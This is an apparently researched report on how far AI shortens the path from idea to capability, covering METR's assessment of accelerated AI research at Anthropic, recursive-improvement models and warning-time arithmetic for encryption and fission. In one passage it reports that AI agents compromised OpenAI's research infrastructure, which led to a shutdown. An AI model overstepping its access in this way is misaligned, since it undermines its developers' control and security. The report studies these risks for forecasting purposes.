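The factors below are for late 2026, like those for desk research and software.

| Component | Low | Middle | High | What a careless or malicious user could skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | Safety tests and some repeats |
| Human trials | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Most or all of them |
| Approval | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | All of it |
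| Production | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Large scale and quality control |
| Adoption | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | All of it, if one user is enough |

For experiments, the low value comes from Roche and the high value from Insilico, which says it reaches a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months while others take two and a half to four years. Both figures are the companies' own and include some desk research. The middle value is a judgement between the two.

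The low value for trials is based on the industry's figures, which show no gain so far, and the high value is close to the saving from halving enrolment time and gaps. The high value for approval is the difference in length between a standard and a priority review. The production values come from the factory example. The adoption estimate is the least certain because its high value comes from South African cotton, where AI played no part. Online software needs a separate estimate because its adoption can already take only days.

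These factors apply to people who carry out every step. Someone who doesn't care about side effects can skip the trials that look for them, and someone acting in secret won't ask for approval. Both still have to wait for cells to grow and equipment to arrive, and they may lack the laboratory skill to make the technology work. If they skip tests, they also won't know whether it works. This matters to an army that wants a reliable weapon, but perhaps not to a group that would accept a low chance of success.

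AI can shorten the lag by a larger factor for someone who skips steps. In the 24-year example, suppose experiments take two of the seven years given to experiments and trials. With the middle values for every component, AI cuts a careful developer's lag from 24 years to about 15.4, a factor of 1.6. A user who skips trials, approval and adoption would need 15 years without AI and about eight with it, a factor of 1.9.

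The example assumed that production ran alongside the trials and added no time, but for the careless user, who runs no trials, it could add to the lag. If production takes two years, this user needs 17 years without AI and 9.6 with it, so AI shortens the lag by a factor of 1.8. That is still a proportionally larger reduction than the careful developer gets, because trials, approval and adoption are among the steps that AI speeds up least.

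## How far AI shortens the path from idea to working system in AI development

AI developers can responsibly skip most of the steps that slow medicine down, because testing a new way of training a language model doesn't require cell cultures or patients. The people who find an improvement often work for the company that will build it into a product, which also shortens the path to deployment. Their experiments are computer programs, which an AI agent can write, run and analyse without a robot or a technician.

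A developer can also use a finished model immediately, and its researchers may have access weeks before customers do. Once employees outside research start using the model, for example to process contracts, the developer has deployed it in the sense used here, even if the public doesn't know it exists.

If AI can shorten the lag in any field, it should be able to do so in AI development. A shorter lag there would also change the estimates for other fields, because better models would arrive sooner and raise the speed-up factors for desk research, software and experiments.

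### From idea to release

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI development as a loop in which researchers design an improvement, write tests of performance, build the software to try the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

Most of the ideas still seem to come from people. High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and people set the priorities. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers a second OpenAI report, from November, for which the company interviewed its researchers. The researchers credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining,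 the first phase of training. They also criticised the agents' research judgment.

An experiment often means training a small model with and without a proposed change. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher recalled people skipping some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and said AI had led them to try far more. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had also grown. Agents are much better at some parts of this work than others. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models).

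The main training run is harder to shorten. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that training each new generation could take months. The minimum time follows from the hardware:

training time = calculations needed / (number of chips × calculations per chip per day × share of that capacity in use)

Suppose a training run takes 90 days and uses 40% of its chips' computing capacity. If agents improve the software to raise that to 50%, the run takes 72 days, which is 1.25 times as fast. Larger savings require more chips or a method that needs fewer calculations.

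Safety and security problems can interrupt training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction therefore slowed Astra much more than it slowed OpenAI's research as a whole.

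Outsiders rarely learn when an AI company's staff first get access to a model. OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher jumped in late July, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that employees had just gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Writing on 6 September, he referred to the model as already released. If he is right about the jump, staff had the model for about six weeks at most before the public did.

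Researchers do not seem to have systematically measured how long a published method takes to reach the leading models, so forecasters have to rely on individual cases. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the transformer, a year after Google researchers described that architecture. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview with OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew, gives the step from o1-preview to o3 as an example of an obvious improvement that took months. The step was to let the model use tools while it reasoned, and the two releases were seven months apart. These delays are far shorter than the 6.66 years between a paper and a patent that cites it directly, but both cases are successes picked in hindsight.

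### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

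METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

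| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Judgment of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | about 2 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR found that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the main result is less certain than the interval suggests. The team also said it would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was.

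METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

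1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The evidence is also strongest for tasks with clear answers, which computers can grade.

AI was still mainly helping people with research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could soon change. This matters to regulators partly because a doubling of progress through AI is one of Anthropic's own risk thresholds, and because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks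 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an earlier warning level.

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's progress takes a little over six months, and at 1.4 times it takes between eight and nine. But a faster pace does not necessarily mean a shorter lag. Anthropic's researchers now try far more ideas, so some of the gain probably came from pursuing more of them at once rather than from finishing each one sooner.

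In informal Slack polls, employees reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, the polls are compatible with a doubling of the overall pace, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Stage | Months without AI | Speed-up factor | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
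| Idea, design and coding | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Experiments | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Training run | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Testing before internal use | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Total | 9 | | 4.75 |

Getting from idea to working system is 1.9 times as fast, although the researchers' own work is 12 times as fast. Making that work instant would save only about another week.

### Whether the whole field has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The best score from any developer on Epoch AI's own index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. Coding agents were still weak in 2024, so they can hardly explain that change.

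In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist used the same index to question METR's explanation. The best score in the industry has risen at a roughly constant rate since the 2024 acceleration. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast and took the lead. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Both companies could therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which Anthropic was a year or more behind.

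This would fit METR's estimate, which is only 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. It would also mean that much of Anthropic's gain came from a method a competitor already had, and that AI assistance explains less than 80% of the gain.

METR's data on unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely, but they do not settle whether AI caused it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the model Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, and that the internal models rule this out. But nostalgebraist also expects a lasting change, so the disagreement is about its cause, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material.

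Future data could help separate the explanations. If a late switch to reasoning models caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other developers with similar assistants should speed up too. Better tests would also help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's most recent results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

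### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs. By its index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on ratings Claude produced.

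A 26% share can't by itself account for a doubling of the pace. Even if Claude did that work instantly and without supervision, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1/0.74, or 1.35. Most of the gain would have to come from work that people still lead with AI help, or from causes other than AI.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. These figures include all the time agents spend running, even when they produce nothing useful, so Fortune (2026) went too far in describing the August figure as more than three days of research output per human day.

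*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Success rates are more informative than running time. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may be due to researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

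Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task, spends half an hour explaining it to an agent and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The expected time is:

0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3 hours

At a success rate of 23%, the task takes an average of 2.8 hours, so the researcher saves almost no time. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, about 1.4 times as fast as without AI. The gain is larger if a failed attempt leaves something useful or if the researcher can fix it with a short hint.

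In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and author Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Forecasters often measure an AI system's ability by the length of task, in human working hours, that it completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam puts this length at about 27 hours for the best models of September 2026, while the corresponding estimate from work inside OpenAI is only about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold.

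Some of that gap may arise because researchers give agents tasks that nobody could complete as stated, an objection Naam discusses. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a trial described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. Unlike METR, Naam had little data from Anthropic, which might be further ahead.

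These findings support a speed-up factor of about 1.5 in late 2026 for the path from idea to a model in internal use, with a range of 1.1 to 2.5. At 1.5, a nine-month path would take about six months. The ends of the range come from attributing to AI 80% of the increase in METR's lowest and highest alternative estimates. The 1.5 lies between 1.7, which METR's main result implies, and 1.3, which results from including other developers. It may be too high, because it assumes that the lag fell by the same factor as the pace rose.

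### When better AI speeds up the next round

The factor could change quickly, because each improvement in AI could make the next one easier to find. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research. A company could run orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers. Every software improvement they found, including better training methods, network designs and data, would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so the loop could run without new chips.

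Diminishing returns work against this. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and each further one takes more effort. The outcome depends on the returns to research, which Eth and Davidson call *r*:

*r* = the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles

When software efficiency doubles, the AI researchers get through twice as much work in a month. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

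time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table gives these times in months, with the first doubling assumed to take six.

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
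| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, take over 15 years in the first row and less than a year and a half in the last. Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so the model must stop being accurate at some point, but nothing in it indicates when.

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster, which suggests that *r* is above 1. They conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months. However, the computing power used for experiments also grew over the years they studied. If that growth contributed to past progress, the returns to researchers' work alone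 are lower than this comparison suggests.

### Scarce chips and long training runs

More AI researchers may not help much if they all have to queue for the same chips. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, in the sense that

research speed ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power)

and that the computing power stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and the exponent in the formula for the next doubling becomes 1/*r* − 1/2. With *r* at 2, every doubling takes six months. The acceleration has disappeared, and *r* now has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

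Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the computing term grows as fast as software efficiency and the original formula applies again. This works best if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. If researchers can only learn what they need from experiments close to full size, and full size keeps growing, more efficient software may not let them run many more experiments.

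So far the supply of computing power has kept growing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its computing spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic kept up that fourfold growth, its spending would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years, which few investors could finance. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Globaia notes, however, that METR's view changed several times during the assessment and that it may have missed some bottlenecks.

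Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses the computing limit to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. Progress in AI comes from better software and from more training compute. If only the software side has sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's results, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
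2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, as in the square-root formula, researchers' work must have become 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers must keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. This brings the estimate to about 10.

The result is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but this agreement only weakly confirms it. The argument assumes that AI caused the acceleration, which is the point in dispute, and the polls are also rough evidence.

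Training time sets another limit. If each generation of AI takes three months to train and has to finish before the next can start, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers are. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs. But a developer whose algorithm needs half the calculations can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, and can't get both benefits in full. Improvements to the software around a finished model need no new training run, so they could continue in the meantime.

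### Forecasts of full automation

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They used several methods, including these:

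| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, limited to runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of employees' own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of them rely on recent trends and several use data from Anthropic alone. The earliest date also comes from a model that had predicted the new evidence poorly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure doesn't correct whatever made the model wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach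 firm conclusions about the cause.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

The short forecasts depend on AI having caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, and on progress continuing to speed up as AI takes over more of the work. Naam's data on real tasks and a tight limit on computing power would both favour later dates. Opinion has also shifted quickly in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that its host recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect a longer wait, but another shift was well under way by the time the video came out.

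These dates matter for other technologies because most lags last for years, and work done late in a lag will use the AI available then. Suppose a project still needs ten years of desk research. At the current factor of 2, it would take five years. If the factor rose to 10 after two years, four years' worth of the work would be done by then, and the remaining six would take about seven months, for a total of 2.6 years instead of five.

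## Turning a shorter lag into an estimate of warning time

A government with five years' notice of a dangerous technology is still in trouble if it needs six years to prepare. The fifth step of the estimate therefore compares warning time, from the first observable sign to a usable capability, with response time, which is how long decision-makers need to choose protective measures and put them in place. The difference is the usable margin:

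usable margin = warning time − response time

If the margin is negative, protection arrives too late.

A long lag doesn't guarantee a long warning time, as the history of PCR showed. Officials have to see a sign, understand it and have some way to act on it.

Many people who saw an official warning about encryption in December 2026 could not tell what it meant. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA did not name the methods that the discoveries had weakened.

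In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, the experts interviewed by Geller (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to switch quickly to replacement encryption. This advice was possible because the replacements already existed. Officials can act on a warning sign they only partly understand if a response is ready.

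### Fission and factoring

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split. Both results were in print by February 1939, which gave experts a public warning sign, and within months physicists in several countries understood that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible.

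The physicist Leo Szilard had urged colleagues since early 1939 to keep work on chain reactions secret, and during 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried research on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. He could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery of fission.

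About 45 of those 79 months had passed when General Leslie Groves took charge of the American project in September 1942. Much of the remaining 34 went into building plants. The middle speed-up factors for late 2026 are 2 for desk research and laboratory experiments and 1.2 for production. As a rough illustration, applying the first factor to the first period and the second to the rest gives 22.5 months and about 28 months, for a total lag of a little over four years. This estimate may be too short, because some of the early delay came from governments that were slow to commit money.

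The mathematician Peter Shor's 1994 discovery has given far more warning. Shor showed how a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines, could factor very large numbers. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if factoring is hard. Shor's algorithm also breaks encryption and signatures based on elliptic curves. Cryptographers could read the algorithm and see what it threatened, but nobody had a machine that could run it.

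| | Nuclear fission | Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | December 1938 | 1994 |
| What was still missing | Enough uranium-235 or plutonium | A large, reliable quantum computer |
| What outsiders could follow | Papers until about 1940 | Detailed papers until 2026, when some researchers began to withhold methods |
| Available protection | None for a city under attack | New encryption, with US standards since 2024 |
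| Dangerous capability | After 6 years and 7 months | Not reached after 32 years |

Governments did not use all of this time well. The US standards agency, NIST, did not ask for algorithms that could resist quantum computers until 2016, according to *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026). Until then, encryption was protected mainly by the difficulty of building a quantum computer that could break it. If engineers had built one within 20 years of Shor's discovery, it would have arrived before NIST's request.

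### The encryption race in late 2026

Researchers have greatly reduced the estimated computing resources needed for the attack. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, measure these resources by multiplying the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by the running time. For RSA with 2,048-bit keys, this product has fallen by five orders of magnitude in about fifteen years, halving roughly every eleven months. Some of the fall comes from more optimistic assumptions about hardware. Even so, an official who tracked only the size of quantum computers would have missed much of the progress, because the size an attacker needs has also been shrinking.

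The table gives three estimates from 2026. The first is from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. The second is from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The third is by Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds the "cat qubits" in that estimate.

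| Hardware | Qubits to break 256-bit elliptic curves | Qubits to break 2,048-bit RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | under 500,000 | not estimated |
| Neutral atoms | 19,000 to 26,000 | 67,000 to 102,000 |
| Cat qubits | up to 30,000 | about 23,000 |

The design that needs the fewest qubits may not be the first to pose a threat. Google's estimate assumes error rates that its small processors have already achieved, so the main task is to build a much bigger machine. The estimate for cat qubits assumes that each one would go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If each had one such error an hour instead, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Breaking RSA takes billions of operations without a mistake, while a quantum computer without error correction can manage only thousands.

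Defenders have made uneven progress. Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, started work on post-quantum encryption in 2017. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to its network now use it to agree on secret keys. But the certificates that prove a website's identity still rely on older methods. An executive order from June 2026 requires the US government's most important systems to have post-quantum protection for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035.

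For some information, the deadline comes earlier than the first working machine. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca allows for this, and in the terms used here it reads:

margin for a secret = warning time − response time − time the secret must last

Suppose a suitable quantum computer is nine years away and the switch to new encryption takes four. An organisation whose secrets expire at once has five years to spare. If its secrets must last ten years, it is five years short, because a message sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 14 and an attacker could read it in year nine.

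AI has now added another threat. The agencies described the discoveries of December 2026 as a danger "alongside" quantum computing, which suggests at least some of the attacks would not need a quantum computer. If so, the lack of quantum hardware, which has given defenders three decades to prepare, would no longer protect the affected methods.

### What happens when progress doubles

For AI itself, a developer or government can set two thresholds in advance. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which it judges that a serious risk begins. The early-warning threshold is lower and should leave time to act before models reach the capability threshold.

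Suppose that models normally take 12 months to get from the early-warning threshold to the capability threshold, and that protection takes nine months to prepare. That leaves a margin of three months. If models improve twice as fast, they reach the capability threshold in six months, three months before the protection is ready. This is realistic, since METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

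| Pace of progress | Warning time (months) | Margin (months) | Response speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +3 | none |
| 1.33 | 9 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 6 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 2, then 4 from halfway | 4.5 | −4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −5 | 2.25 |

In the fourth row, the first half of the improvement takes three months at twice the old pace, and the second half takes one and a half months at four times the old pace. For a constant pace, the last column follows from this rule:

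response speed-up needed = pace × response time / old warning time

At a pace of 2, this gives 2 × 9 / 12 = 1.5, but responding 1.5 times as fast only brings the margin up to zero. To restore the original three-month margin, officials would have to respond in three months, three times as fast as before.

Officials who don't notice the acceleration can fall further behind than the table shows. If they believe they have 12 months and need nine to prepare protection, they may spend the first three gathering more evidence. Protection is then ready in month 12, but models reach the capability threshold in month six, so protection is six months late instead of three.

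The calculation also assumes that a dangerous use requires only further AI progress. If it required six months of AI progress followed by six months of building equipment, doubling the pace of AI progress would cut the warning time from twelve months to nine, and the nine-month response would be just in time. A forecaster should therefore split the warning time into components, as with the lag.

The average margin can be positive even when the risk of being late is high. Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 14 months, and the response takes seven months. The average warning time is eight months, so the average margin is plus one month. Yet protection would arrive too late in two cases out of three. Officials need to know the probability of a negative margin, and roughly how bad things would be in each case.

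### Tests and unreleased models

Testers can't report that a model has crossed a threshold until they test it. If they test every six months, and models are equally likely to cross the early-warning threshold at any time between tests, they learn of the crossing three months late on average and six months late at worst. In the example with 12 months between thresholds, the worst case leaves six months of warning. If progress were twice as fast, the thresholds would be only six months apart, and the worst case would leave no warning.

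The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance rises by 68% in the six months between tests. If it doubled every four months, it would rise by 183%. To keep the rise between tests at 68%, testers would have to test every three months. They would also have to interpret the results faster, because performance would rise as much during one month of analysis as it previously did in two.

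Outsiders face another delay because companies use their models before releasing them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They found these "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly, but the public heard nothing official until December. Anyone who judged AI's ability in cryptography by released models could have been months out of date.

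The companies will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Like the silence over fission in the 1940s, this secrecy makes it harder for attackers to copy the work, but also harder for outsiders to judge the danger. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their attack on elliptic curves but tried to let outsiders judge the danger by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical check that they have a working design of the stated size, which doesn't show the design itself. This lets defenders trust the estimate while revealing little to attackers.

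Faster progress doesn't by itself shorten the delays for testing and release, so doubling the pace cuts outsiders' warning time by more than half. Suppose that staff use each model for six weeks before its release, about the most that Willison's guess implies for GPT-6 Astra, and that outside testers then take another three months on average to discover that it has crossed the early-warning threshold. These delays total four and a half months. At the old pace, they reduce outsiders' warning time from 12 months to seven and a half. At the doubled pace, they reduce it from six months to one and a half, a fifth of what outsiders had at the old pace.

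This example counts the danger from the moment a model can do harm inside the company, through theft or misuse by an employee. If only the public would misuse the model, the danger starts at its release, and outsiders regain the six weeks of warning. The company can also use those weeks to find and fix problems. Internal use therefore helps defenders against public misuse, provided that the company looks for the danger and tells them about it.

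The two companies' separate discoveries suggest, worryingly, that such a head start may be short. If two teams found weaknesses within a few months of each other, a third with similar models might soon do so too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The two teams may have found different weaknesses, though, and finding a weakness is not the same as having a practical attack. Without those details, outsiders can't work out how much usable time the head start gives.

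### One attacker and many defenders

Warning time ends when an attacker first uses a capability, because the attacker needs it to work only once. Defenders may have to protect millions of systems, and a fix protects only the systems that have adopted it, so response time often has to include adoption.

How widely a protection must be adopted depends on the kind of harm. If criminals steal from one unprotected account at a time, protecting 90% of accounts prevents a large share of the losses, although the criminals will concentrate on the rest. But if an attacker can forge the signature on a software update, a single weak point could let malicious code into every device that trusts the signature, so 90% protection might prevent very little.

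Some systems can't adopt the fix at all. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable to a quantum computer. Many of the owners have lost their keys and can't move the coins to a safer address. No amount of warning would let those owners protect their coins, although Bitcoin's users could agree to make the coins unspendable.

Defenders have an advantage where a few companies control much of the infrastructure. A Cloudflare executive told Caballar that about a quarter of the internet flows through the company's network, so an upgrade there protects many websites at once. But the connection between Cloudflare and a website's own server may need a separate upgrade, which Cloudflare can't complete alone.

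### How much of the response AI can speed up

The arithmetic so far assumes that the response still takes nine months, but AI can help defenders too. The table splits the nine months into stages with invented lengths and applies the middle speedup factors estimated earlier for desk research, software and adoption. It assumes that AI doesn't speed up the decision.

| Part of the response | Months without AI | Speed-up factor | Months with AI |
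|---|---|---|---|
| Check and interpret the sign | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Decide what to do | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Write and test a software fix | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Install it widely | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9 | | 6.8 |

The response is 1.3 times as fast but would need to be 1.5 times as fast at doubled pace, so the protection arrives almost a month late. With the high factors of 3, 1.9 and 2 for the parts that AI speeds up, the response would take 5.2 months and arrive in time. If AI made checking and programming instant but installation only 1.2 times as fast, the response would take 4.5 months, just matching the warning time if the pace doubles again halfway. Any further saving would have to come from faster decisions or installation.

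People can speed up those parts without AI when they take a threat seriously. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for complete post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027 because research accelerated by AI had made the change more urgent. As of December 2026, that leaves about one year instead of two to three. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. These are still plans, and they come from companies that have skilled engineers and could use standards that were already finished.

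Other groups may find it much harder to decide. Babbush and colleagues note that changes to a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, need broad agreement among its users, and that earlier proposals to increase Bitcoin's data requirements caused disputes and splits. Post-quantum signatures take up more space, so adopting them could lead to the same dispute. Even if an AI system wrote the software in days, users could still argue for years about whether to adopt it.

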